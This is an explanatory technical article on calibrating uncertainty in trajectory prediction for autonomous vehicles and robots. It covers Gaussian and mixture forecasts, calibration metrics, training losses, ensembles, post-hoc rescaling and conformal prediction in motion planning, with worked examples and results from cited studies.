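# Calibrated uncertainty in trajectory prediction for self-driving cars and fast robots

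## Predicted trajectories and what it means for their uncertainty to be calibrated

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where other moving things will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars do it for pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and fast robots do it for people walking nearby or for a ball in flight. A trajectory is a series of positions at successive future moments, and the prediction horizon is how far ahead the last of those moments lies, commonly three to eight seconds on the road. The forecast is always uncertain, and a vehicle can use that uncertainty sensibly only if it is stated correctly. A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, of all the cyclists given a 90% chance of being inside a certain area, nine in ten turn out to be there.

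Most self-driving software has four stages. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as pedestrian or truck. The predictor uses the recent motion of those objects, and usually a map, to forecast how each will move. The planner picks a path and speed that let the vehicle make progress while avoiding places where others are likely to be. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later.

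The planner has no other source of information about what road users will do next. If the predictor confidently predicts the wrong position for a car, the planner acts on that error until new observations change the forecast, which can be too late at speed. In 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its driving software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the problem as an "inaccurately confident prediction".

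### Why the forecast is a distribution

A single predicted trajectory is not enough, because what the sensors measure does not determine the future. The measurements are noisy, and an error of 0.5 m/s in a pedestrian's estimated speed becomes an error of 1.5 m in position after three seconds, even if the pedestrian keeps walking the same way. Sensors also cannot measure what a person intends to do. *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor, trained on drone recordings of urban traffic, that forecasts each car's position three seconds ahead. Some of the most uncertain cases were ordinary. One car could have been about to turn left or go straight, and its turn signal was not visible from above. Another was making a U-turn, whose shape depends on the driver's skill. A third, travelling at 79 km/h, was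 approaching a car going 47 km/h in the next lane and might or might not have overtaken it within the three seconds.

A car that may turn or go straight has two modes, or possible actions, each with its own probability. Many predictors therefore output a mixture. They assign each road user a handful of modes, and each mode a Gaussian (a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution) at every future moment. Each Gaussian has a mean position and a covariance, a 2×2 matrix that gives the size, shape and direction of the spread around the mean. The density of the future position $x$ is $\sum_j p_j\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability of mode $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\Sigma_j$ are its mean and covariance.

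Combining the modes into one Gaussian can misrepresent where a car will be. Suppose the car will be at one of two equally likely places 20 m apart, with a spread of 0.5 m around each. A single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance has a standard deviation of about 10 m along the line between them, and its peak is midway, where the car will almost certainly not be. Li and colleagues give a related example in which the covariance partly reflects the road layout. A driver at a fork and a driver at a T-junction both choose between left and right and are equally hard to predict, but the covariance is much larger at the T-junction because its two branches are further apart.

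Uncertainty also grows with the horizon, and faster than in proportion. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, forecast cars on German motorways from three seconds of observed motion. Their most accurate model has a root-mean-square position error of 0.04 m at one second, 0.51 m at three and 1.87 m at five. The model predicts acceleration and turning rate and calculates positions from them, so a steady acceleration error of 0.3 m/s², for example, shifts the predicted position by $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.3 \cdot t^2$, which is 0.15 m after one second and 3.75 m after five. Motorway driving is easier to predict than city driving. On two datasets that include city driving, the learned predictors that Shah and colleagues tested were off by 0.8 to 1.5 m at three seconds and by 10 to 12 m at eight, even counting only the best of five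 guesses.

All of this is uncertainty in the world as the sensors show it, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. More training data of the same type can't remove it, but a different type of data might. A camera that sees turn signals would resolve the left-turn case above, though it would do little for the U-turn. The other component, epistemic uncertainty, comes from the limits of what the model has seen. The training data of Li and colleagues contained no off-ramps. When a car in the test data approached one at high speed, separately trained copies of their model disagreed, and some predicted positions off the road. Because the training data were mostly slow traffic, this disagreement also rose with speed, much more strongly in unfamiliar locations (a correlation of 0.71) than in familiar ones (0.25 to 0.29).

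When both components are covariances, they add, $\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\Sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}+\Sigma_{\text{epistemic}}$, and the planner normally uses the total. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also only test the total, not whether the predictor has divided its uncertainty correctly between the two components. That division matters when the vehicle meets a situation for which nobody has outcomes yet.

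### Calibration, sharpness and accuracy

A prediction region is an area that should contain the true future position with a stated probability, and coverage is the share of cases in which it does. A predictor is calibrated if coverage matches the stated probability at every level, so that, for example, its 90% regions contain the true position 90% of the time. If coverage is lower than stated, the regions are too small and the predictor is overconfident; if coverage is higher, the predictor is underconfident. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) links overconfidence to collisions on plans that looked safe, and underconfidence to robots that fail to make progress on their tasks.

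A single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Even when forecasts are calibrated, about one car in ten will end up outside its 90% region. The standard reference, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), defines calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for trajectories means how small the regions are. Accuracy is separate from both, and is how close the central prediction comes to the true position, regardless of the region around it.

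A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues first draws a number $\mu$, which stands for the current state of the weather, from a standard normal distribution. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues that second distribution as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every time. Both are calibrated in the sense above, but the climatological 90% interval is 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal one. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), such forecasters differ only in the information they use.

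A calibrated predictor can still be of little use to a planner. If 30% of the people standing at a certain crossing step out, a predictor that assigns 30% to everybody is calibrated, but the planner must slow down for all of them or for none. A predictor that assigns 95% to people already leaning off the kerb and 2% to people facing away may be no better calibrated, but it lets the planner slow down only for those likely to step out. In the nuScenes driving data used in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a forecast that each vehicle will keep its present velocity has a final position error below 23.8 m in 90% of cases. Circles of that radius around the forecast positions therefore have the right coverage on average, 90%, but they are large enough to cover most intersections entirely.

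Even an absurd prediction region can have exactly 90% coverage. For example, a predictor could output the entire map with probability 90% and a single faraway point otherwise.

Sharpness alone is not a good guide either. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the example of a forecast with zero variance, which is as sharp as possible but can still be far from the outcome. In the robot-navigation tests of *ELLIPSE* (2026), the variant with the smallest 90% regions also had the worst coverage. That variant's regions were sized on clean demonstrations, where errors are smaller than in the test conditions. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, so smaller regions are better only if the coverage holds.

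A predictor can even become better calibrated while becoming less accurate. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) trained the same pedestrian predictor twice on ETH, a small dataset, once with the usual training objective (negative log-likelihood) and once with their own objective, which targets calibration. The first version missed by 1.14 m on average, and its coverage (how often its predicted regions contained the pedestrian) was off by 0.157, averaged over a hundred probability levels. The second version missed by 3.25 m, but its coverage was off by only 0.060. An average error of 3.25 m is poor for a pedestrian predictor, and Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute the large errors on ETH to overfitting.

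### The two-dimensional Gaussian case

For a Gaussian forecast the ideal coverage has an exact formula. Let $\mu$ be the predicted position, $\Sigma$ the covariance and $x$ the true position. The squared Mahalanobis distance

$$d^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

is the squared distance from the prediction, measured in units of the stated spread in each direction. Say the stated standard deviation of a car's position is 2 m along the lane and 0.3 m across it. If the car ends up 1 m further along than predicted, $d^2=0.25$, which is unremarkable. If it ends up 1 m to the side, $d^2=11.1$, which should happen less than once in a hundred cases.

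If the forecast is right, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each dimension of the plane. In two dimensions this distribution is unusually simple. With equal spread $\sigma$ in both directions, the probability of landing within distance $R$ of the mean is

$$\int_0^R \frac{r}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}\,dr = 1-e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2},$$

and rescaling the axes extends the result to any covariance: $P(d^2\le k^2)=1-e^{-k^2/2}$. Setting $k$ to 1, 2 and 3 gives 39%, 86% and 99%. These are lower than the familiar 68%, 95% and 99.7%, which belong to one dimension, and anybody who sizes a region on the ground with the one-dimensional figures will be overconfident without any help from the predictor. Turned around, the formula gives the size of the region for a chosen level $c$, which is the set of points with $d^2\le-2\ln(1-c)$. For 95% the threshold is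 5.99, so the region reaches out to 2.45 standard deviations.

Suppose a predictor outputs a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction for a pedestrian's position two seconds ahead. Its 95% region is a circle of radius 2.45 × 0.5 = 1.22 m. How often the pedestrian is inside that circle depends on the true standard deviation. If the predicted value is $s$ and the true one is $\sigma$, a region with nominal coverage $c$ has actual coverage $1-(1-c)^{s^2/\sigma^2}$.

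| True sigma | Pedestrian inside the "50%" circle (0.59 m) | Pedestrian inside the "95%" circle (1.22 m) | Radius that would really hold 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 94% | over 99.99% | 0.61 m |
| 0.5 m | 50% | 95% | 1.22 m |
| 1 m | 16% | 53% | 2.45 m |

If the true sigma is 1 m, a planner that steers just clear of the circle estimates its risk at one in twenty, but the pedestrian is outside the circle nearly half the time. If the true sigma is 0.25 m, the pedestrian is almost always inside the circle, but the circle has four times the area it needs. On a narrow street, the extra area may make the vehicle stop when it could have passed.

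A single scaling factor seldom corrects a real predictor's uncertainty. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues checked Social-LSTM, a widely used pedestrian predictor, in its ordinary form on four sets of recordings. On average, its 1-sigma regions held about 54% of true positions when they should have held 39%, and its 3-sigma regions held about 89% when they should have held 99%. The predictor was underconfident near the centre and overconfident at the edge, a sign that the actual errors have more small values and more very large ones than a Gaussian. Inflating all the covariances would repair the outer regions but make the inner ones worse. The outer regions matter most for collision avoidance, and the true position fell outside the 3-sigma region about one time in nine, rather than the one in ninety expected under a Gaussian.

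### The measures, and what each leaves out

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over all future moments and all test cases. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last moment only. With $S$ cases and $T$ future moments,

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{ST}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat p_{t,s}-p_{t,s}\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert\hat p_{T,s}-p_{T,s}\rVert .$$

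Both metrics measure only accuracy, so multiplying every predicted covariance by a hundred changes neither. They are also averages, so they don't show how the errors are distributed. An ADE of 0.44 m could come from an error of 0.44 m in every case, or from nineteen perfect forecasts and one with an error of 8.8 m.

The variants minADE and minFDE score only the closest to the truth of several sampled trajectories for each road user. This is a fair way to check that the samples include the right mode, but it makes the predictor look more accurate than it is in use. Chugh and Dorn's best model has an FDE of 1.49 m for its central prediction and a minFDE of 0.33 m over 80 samples. A planner can't count on the smaller error, because it can't know which sample is closest until the road user has reached its final position.

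Coverage at each probability level tests calibration directly. For each level $c$, the test computes the share $C(c)$ of true positions that fall inside the predicted region, where $d^2\le-2\ln(1-c)$, and plots it against $c$. A calibrated predictor's curve follows the diagonal, an overconfident one's lies below it, and an underconfident one's lies above it. The plot doesn't show how large the regions are, so even a climatological forecaster, which always predicts the long-run distribution, passes. Coverage should therefore always be reported together with region size.

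Expected calibration error (ECE) boils that plot down to one number, the average gap between the curve and the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lvert C(c_\ell)-c_\ell\rvert ,$$

where Chugh and Dorn use the $L=19$ levels from 5% to 95%. The absolute value throws away the direction of the error. In the pedestrian example, a true sigma of 1 m and a true sigma of 0.25 m both give an ECE of 0.31, although one predictor is dangerous and the other merely timid. ECE also weights the 10% level as heavily as the 95% level, which no planner does. After Chugh and Dorn resized their regions using past errors, the 95% regions held 95.4% and 95.7% of true positions for their two models, and yet the ECE of both was still 0.11. Getting one level right had left others wrong. Whether that matters depends on which levels the planner reads.

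ECE values from different papers may not be comparable either. Shah and colleagues measure the gap perpendicular to the diagonal instead of vertically, which gives a value about 30% smaller for the same miscalibration.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores the whole distribution at once. For a Gaussian forecast the score of one position is

$$\ln 2\pi+\tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma+\tfrac12 d^2 ,$$

and lower is better. The middle term grows with the size of the region and the last one with the miss relative to the stated spread, so neither huge regions nor tiny ones can win. In the pedestrian example the average NLL is 4.45 when the true sigma is 1 m, against 2.84 for a forecast that stated 1 m correctly. When the true sigma is 0.25 m it is 0.70, against 0.07 for the correct forecast. Overconfidence by a factor of two thus costs 1.61 and underconfidence by the same factor 0.64, an asymmetry that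 suits safety work. The trouble is that NLL mixes calibration with difficulty. The miscalibrated forecast for the easy pedestrian (0.70) scores far better than the calibrated one for the hard pedestrian (2.84), so an NLL means something only beside another NLL on the same data.

NLL and ECE can rank predictors differently. Shah and colleagues included a crude baseline that assumes each road user keeps its current velocity and uses a sigma of 0.14 m at every future time. On nuPlan, a planning benchmark made from recorded driving, this baseline had the best ECE at three seconds, 0.08 against 0.17 and 0.19 for two learned predictors, but its NLL was 40, against −1.5 and −1.7. The likely reason is that, with a sigma of 0.14 m, a forecast that is 2 m off has a $d^2$ of about 200 and adds about 100 to the NLL, but counts as only one miss in the coverage calculation. Shah and colleagues call the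 learned predictor with the lower NLL better calibrated, although its ECE at three seconds is slightly worse. Favoring NLL seems right for a vehicle, since a 2 m error is more serious than a 0.4 m error. Still, "better calibrated" in a paper's summary may refer to either metric.

### What an average can hide

Every measure above averages over road users, situations and moments, so the average can be good even when the predictions fail for a particular road user, situation or moment. Suppose 95% of the objects in a test set are cars, with 97% coverage, and 5% are cyclists, with 57% coverage. The overall coverage is then 95%.

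Gaps of that size do occur. The clearest measured case comes from forecasts of injury severity in road crashes, a different problem with the same statistics. In *CHOIR* (2026), a single threshold for everyone covered 94.7% of ordinary drivers but only 37% to 62% of cases in small groups such as people without seat belts. The nuScenes experiment in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows a similar problem for trajectories. The constant-velocity forecast's error stays within 20.2 m in 90% of cases when vehicles drive straight, but the 90% bound rises to 29.7 m when they turn. Regions sized on straight driving are therefore too small at junctions, where vehicles turn and meet pedestrians. For this reason, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical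 Guarantees* for separate regions for intersections, roundabouts and merging zones.

Averaging coverage over the prediction horizon hides failures in the same way. Coverage of 100%, 100%, 100%, 95% and 80% at one to five seconds averages to 95%, which hides the shortfall at five seconds. A fast vehicle needs these later predictions because it takes a long distance to stop. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) reports this pattern for ambulance travel times. A fixed safety margin covered short trips more often than the 90% target, but covered only about 83% of the longest quarter of trips.

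Correct coverage at each moment does not guarantee the same coverage for the whole trajectory. If a forecast gave a 95% region for each of twelve future moments and misses were independent, the true path would stay inside all twelve regions only 54% of the time. Misses actually cluster, because a car that has left its region at three seconds is usually still outside at four, and the true figure can lie anywhere between 40% and 95%. A planner that needs the whole path to be clear should not treat 95% coverage at each step as 95% coverage overall.

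The obvious remedy is to require the stated coverage in each group separately. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) writes this as $P(y\in R\mid G=g)\ge 1-\alpha$ for every group $g$, where $R$ is the prediction region, $y$ the true value and $1-\alpha$ the stated probability, and suggests groups such as types of manoeuvre or stretches of road. However, a group may have too little data to check its coverage. With 100 recorded cyclists, the measured coverage of a region with true coverage of 95% varies by about two percentage points either way from sampling alone. A region with 99% coverage would miss one of the 100 cyclists on average, and a region with only 97% coverage would miss three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

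## Producing uncertainty estimates and correcting them

A recording of traffic shows where each road user went, but not how uncertain that outcome was beforehand. The training data therefore contain no true covariance, and a predictor has to infer the spread from many single outcomes. The methods for doing this differ in how much computation they need and in what they fail to capture. Developers usually compare the resulting estimates with data kept out of training, then widen or narrow them.

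### A network that outputs a mean and a spread

The method that needs the least computation adds outputs to a network that already predicts positions. Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) describe an early version from Uber in *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving*. Their software draws an overhead image of each car's surroundings, showing the map and the other vehicles, with their recent positions as fading trails. A neural network predicts 30 positions over the next three seconds from this image and the car's current speed, acceleration and turning rate. Adding a standard deviation for each position raises the number of outputs from 60 to 90, and the forecast still takes one pass through the network.

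The added outputs also reduced the average error slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71 m. The standard deviation describes the distance between the predicted and true positions, so about 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation, not the 39% that applies to a two-dimensional Gaussian. The observed shares were close to the predicted ones for forecasts three seconds ahead, while forecasts one second ahead were slightly underconfident.

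Training this network from scratch gave poor results, so Djuric and colleagues first trained it on positions alone and then added the standard deviations. When they extended the prediction horizon to six seconds, the error grew steeply beyond three seconds, which they attribute to the lack of separate modes.

### The training loss and its faults

Most such networks learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same quantity that scores a finished forecast. Summed over road users $i$ and future moments $t$, and without its constant, the loss is

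$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i,t}\left[\tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma_{i,t}+\tfrac12\,(x_{i,t}-\mu_{i,t})^{\top}\Sigma_{i,t}^{-1}(x_{i,t}-\mu_{i,t})\right].$$

In principle, the first term, which favours small covariances, balances the second, which is half of $d^2$ and penalises misses. If $D$ is the average $d^2$, multiplying every covariance by $s$ changes the average loss to $\ln s + D/(2s)$ plus a constant, which is lowest at $s = D/2$. Once the loss is at its minimum, no rescaling can lower it, so the best $s$ is 1 and the average $d^2$ is 2, as it is for a calibrated Gaussian in two dimensions.

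But this balance holds only on the training data. A large network can fit its training trajectories more closely than new ones, and its covariances then match the smaller training errors. If errors on new data are twice as large, a nominal 95% region contains the true position only 53% of the time. Coverage can also be wrong when the average $d^2$ is correct, because many small values and a few huge ones can average 2. The loss has no term for coverage, so *CalibTrack* (2026), which tracks pedestrians with several cameras, adds one term for the average $d^2$ and another for coverage at the 86% and 95% levels.

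Covariances can also come out too large because of how the loss weights difficult cases. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trace this to the gradient, which determines how strongly each case changes the network during training. In one dimension, the gradient for the predicted mean is the error divided by the variance, $e/\sigma^2$, which is about $1/e$ once $\sigma$ matches the typical error. A case with an error of 0.2 m then has a gradient of 5, and one with an error of 4 m has a gradient of 0.25. With a squared-error loss, the gradients would be 0.2 and 4, so the difficult case would count for more.

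Training with negative log-likelihood (NLL) can leave a difficult case badly predicted and give it a large variance, which further reduces its weight in training, even though the case may be predictable. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a simple sine curve with very little noise. After ten million updates, the NLL version still missed part of the curve, whereas a version trained on squared error fitted it within a hundred thousand. In a dataset of sliding objects, the NLL network effectively ignored the physical interactions that mattered most. A traffic predictor might treat rare turns in the same way, although Seitzer and colleagues did not test one.

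Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each training example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this multiplier as a constant when calculating the gradient. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta=1$ trains the mean as squared error would. A value of 0.5 generally gave the best compromise between accuracy and likelihood.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues add that the two terms favour opposite changes to the covariance, so training may settle on one that is far too small or far too large. They also object that the loss pushes $d^2$ towards zero, when a calibrated forecast should produce a wide range of values. This objection seems weaker, since increasing the covariance to lower $d^2$ raises the first term. It applies mainly to networks that overfit or whose training ends too early.

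### Mixtures, ensembles and sampling

For a mixture of modes, the loss for one position becomes $-\ln\sum_j p_j\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$. A single pass can still produce the forecast, but the planner then has to check several futures for every road user. These forecasts typically fail because the right mode is missing. Shu and colleagues show an example in which a car at an intersection turned left, although every predicted mode was a lane change to the right. The covariances around those modes would have had to be enormous to include the left turn.

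An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the epistemic uncertainty. Chugh and Dorn trained five versions of their motorway predictor, with different random starting values and slightly different designs. If network $k$ of $K$ predicts mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the total covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\frac1K\sum_k\Sigma_k+\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^{\top}.$$

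The first part is the average spread within each network, and the second is the disagreement between them. Using five networks requires five training runs and five passes per forecast. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. It switches off some of the network's units at random, repeats the forecast (20 times in Chugh and Dorn's version) and measures how much the results vary.

Dropout takes less compute to train than an ensemble but can be slower to run. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CCTR*, measured 256 ms per planning run with dropout, 149 ms with an ensemble and 137 ms with a single network plus a small correction network.

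Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. Chugh and Dorn estimated uncertainty only from the disagreement among five networks of identical design, and regions meant to contain 95% of true positions contained just 25%. Varying the designs raised this to 42%, though the varied networks also differed in size, which may explain part of the gain. Disagreement can indicate an unfamiliar situation, but a predictor still needs a separate estimate of how unpredictable drivers ordinarily are.

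Sampling is useful when no simple formula gives the distribution of future positions. Chugh and Dorn's five networks predict Gaussians for acceleration and turning rate, but the equations of motion that convert these to positions are non-linear. Chugh and Dorn therefore draw 16 random sequences of both from each network and take the mean and covariance of the 80 resulting trajectories. A small sample can misrepresent the distribution. A standard deviation estimated from 16 samples is typically off by about 18%, and an action with a probability of 1% has a 45% chance of not appearing in 80 samples.

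Sampling takes the most computation in diffusion models, which generate each trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) says that reliable estimates need so many samples that a robot may act on an outdated forecast. The paper's method, SCOPE, trains a small extra network to estimate how sharply the probability density $p$ falls off around each predicted trajectory. Near a peak of $p$, the covariance is approximately the inverse of the curvature $-\nabla^2\ln p$, so a sharp peak means a narrow spread. SCOPE needs the computationally heavy derivatives only during training.

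In one of four settings tested in a Y-shaped corridor, estimates from 64, 128 and 256 samples had average negative log-likelihoods of −20, −32 and −44, compared with −61 for SCOPE (lower is better). The results varied widely between cases, especially for the sampled estimates. The approximation describes the distribution only near one peak, so SCOPE relies on a mixture to separate turning from going straight first.

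### Rescaling the covariances after training

The simplest correction multiplies every covariance by one factor, fitted on held-out data. The factor that minimizes the NLL is half the average $d^2$ on those data. If a predictor outputs a sigma of 0.5 m for pedestrians when the true value is 1 m, the average $d^2$ is 8, so the factor is 4 and the corrected sigma is 1 m. Xue and colleagues fit a separate factor for each future moment, which accounted for 11 points of SCOPE's NLL in the setting above.

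Scaling every uncertainty estimate by the same factor is enough only if all the estimates are wrong by the same proportion. Cao and colleagues tested four predictors on 10,000 scenes from Argoverse, a dataset of recorded city driving, and concluded that all four were overconfident overall but that about 14% of individual forecasts were underconfident. Enlarging every estimate would make those forecasts worse. They don't explain how they classified individual forecasts, which can't be done from a single outcome. More convincingly, they found that calibration error rose with speed, acceleration and forecast horizon, and fell as the number of nearby cars increased.

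CCTR has two parts. During training, it adds a term with a weight of 0.1 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL), penalising the gap between each predicted variance and the squared error of that forecast. After training, a small network of 1.5 MB calculates a separate scaling factor for each road user, future moment and direction. Its inputs are overhead images of the last two seconds and, for each road user, the speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest vehicles ahead and behind, and number of nearby cars. The network learns from the validation data by minimising the NLL of the rescaled forecasts. About 13% of the factors are below one, so they shrink the variance.

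Cao and colleagues combined CCTR with five predictors and two planners: RRT*, which searches for a path by random sampling, and NMP, a network trained to imitate human driving. Planning error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. The results for ED-LSTM, the least accurate of the five predictors, were as follows.

| Correction | ECE | Planning error, RRT* | Planning error, NMP |
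|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 8.63 | 3.47 |
| One factor for all forecasts | 0.154 | 6.73 | 2.70 |
| Best earlier method (a blend of scaled and unscaled forecasts) | 0.149 | 5.55 | 2.31 |
| CCTR | 0.134 | 4.60 | 2.15 |

The ECE column is hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues count a true position as covered at level $p$ only if both of its coordinates are below their predicted $p$-quantiles. For a perfectly calibrated forecast with independent errors in the two directions, that happens with probability $p^2$, not $p$, so the forecast would have an ECE of about 0.167, worse than any in the table. If Cao and colleagues calculated coverage as written, their finding of general overconfidence is also doubtful.

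Other results do not depend on this definition. Across ten groups of ED-LSTM forecasts sorted by stated variance, the correlation between variance and actual error was −0.01 before correction and 0.95 with CCTR. Planning errors also fell substantially, and the single factor alone achieved a good part of that reduction. However, these errors measure distance from a human's path, not how well the planner avoids collisions. The planners also used an oval of only one variance as the area where a vehicle might be, so the experiment provides little evidence about the outer regions, which matter most for safety.

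### Conformal prediction

Scaling by likelihood still relies on the Gaussian shape. Conformal prediction sizes the region directly from past errors and works with any predictor, however poor. For a region that should contain a pedestrian's position in three seconds with probability $1-\delta$, the steps are:

1. Set aside $n$ recorded cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
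2. Run the finished predictor on each case and record an error score, such as the distance between the predicted and the true position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In use, draw a circle with that radius around every new prediction.

If the new case is of the same kind as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than the chosen score with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 99 held-out cases and a 90% target, the rank is $100\times0.9=90$, so the radius is the 90th smallest error.

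Guaranteeing a high probability requires many cases, because the rank must not exceed $n$, which means $n\ge 1/\delta-1$. A 99.9% region therefore needs at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 its radius is the largest error among them. With fewer than 999, the region must be infinitely large to satisfy the guarantee.

The minimum gives little margin. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been collected, and an engineer has only one. With 99 cases, the true coverage of a nominal 90% region typically varies by about three percentage points either way. With 999 cases and a 99.9% target, the true miss rate has a 13% chance of being more than double the stated 0.1%.

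A planner usually needs regions that cover the whole path, not just one moment. The simplest method is to split the permitted risk evenly across the time steps. For a total risk of 5% over 12 future steps, each step gets $0.05/12$, or 1 in 240, and needs at least 239 calibration cases. The chance of a miss anywhere on the path is then at most 5%, whether or not misses at different steps are related. Because misses cluster, the regions are usually larger than necessary.

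The condition that new cases resemble the held-out ones is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new cases together does not change their joint distribution. Calibrating in summer and then driving in snow violates it. Treating overlapping moments of one drive as separate cases also violates it, though less visibly, since ten thousand frames from ten drives are closer to ten independent cases than to ten thousand.

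The vehicle's own actions can also break the condition. Prashar (2024) points out in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* that most training data show traffic with little interaction, but in deployment other drivers react to the vehicle. A driver who brakes because a robotaxi has started to merge may move in a way that is rare in the calibration set.

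The error score determines the shape of the region. Chugh and Dorn use the Mahalanobis distance, which keeps the predictor's ellipses and changes only their size. With 685 calibration cases and a 95% target, they take the 652nd smallest score at each future moment. This raised coverage from 62% for the ensemble and 67% for dropout to just above the target. The 62% and 67% figures may be unreliable, because the coverage curves in the same paper show the uncorrected forecasts near the correct level at 95%. The guarantee applies to each moment separately. With 685 cases, a total risk of 5% could be divided among at most 34 moments.

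### Conformal regions in a planner

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses these regions to give a moving robot a safety guarantee. The planner chooses a series of steering and acceleration commands, carries out only the first, then observes the pedestrians again and replans. At each future moment in the plan, the robot must be at least $\epsilon+C$ from a pedestrian's predicted position, where $\epsilon$ is the required safety distance and $C$ is the conformal radius for that moment. A pedestrian who stays within $C$ of the prediction is then at least $\epsilon$ from the robot.

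The planner splits the permitted failure probability $\delta$ over all steps of the journey. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot keeps the safety distance from start to finish. This is stronger than a statement about forecasts, but it depends on three assumptions:

- The calibration data and the new trajectories come from the same distribution.
- The robot's motion does not change how the pedestrians behave.
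- The planner finds a permissible plan at every step.

If the regions fill a narrow street, the last assumption fails and the theorem does not say what the robot should do.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 trajectories with a total risk of 5% over 20 steps. Of 500 new trajectories, 498 (99.6%) stayed inside all their regions, against a target of 95%, which illustrates that splitting the risk evenly is cautious. Replanning with fresh observations also made the robot's paths more direct than following the initial plan.

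They then simulated a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs. That fits the target of at most 5%, although a true rate slightly above 5% could also produce this result. The pedestrians followed recorded trajectories and could not react to the car, so the test satisfied the second assumption by design.

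The CARLA planner also departed from the theory. The journey had 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues split the risk over only 30 because they had few calibration trajectories. Their 1,500 trajectories would have been just enough for 60 steps, but every region would have been as large as the largest calibration error. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the journey, which made the regions smaller than the theorem requires. Their model of the car also did not exactly match the simulated one, so they let the planner violate the distance constraint, with a penalty, when it found no permissible plan. The good result is therefore evidence for the method in this simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee that result.

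### Separate regions for each driving situation

Shu and colleagues calibrate separately for four types of scene in nuPlan, because regions that are right on average can be too small at intersections. They measure errors along the road separately from errors across it, because braking late and drifting out of a lane pose different risks. They also use a copula, a function that describes how errors at different moments occur together, to aim for the stated coverage over the whole eight seconds without the excess caution of splitting the risk evenly between moments.

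| Type of scene | Coverage at 90% target | Average area | Coverage at 95% target | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| "Roundabout" | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

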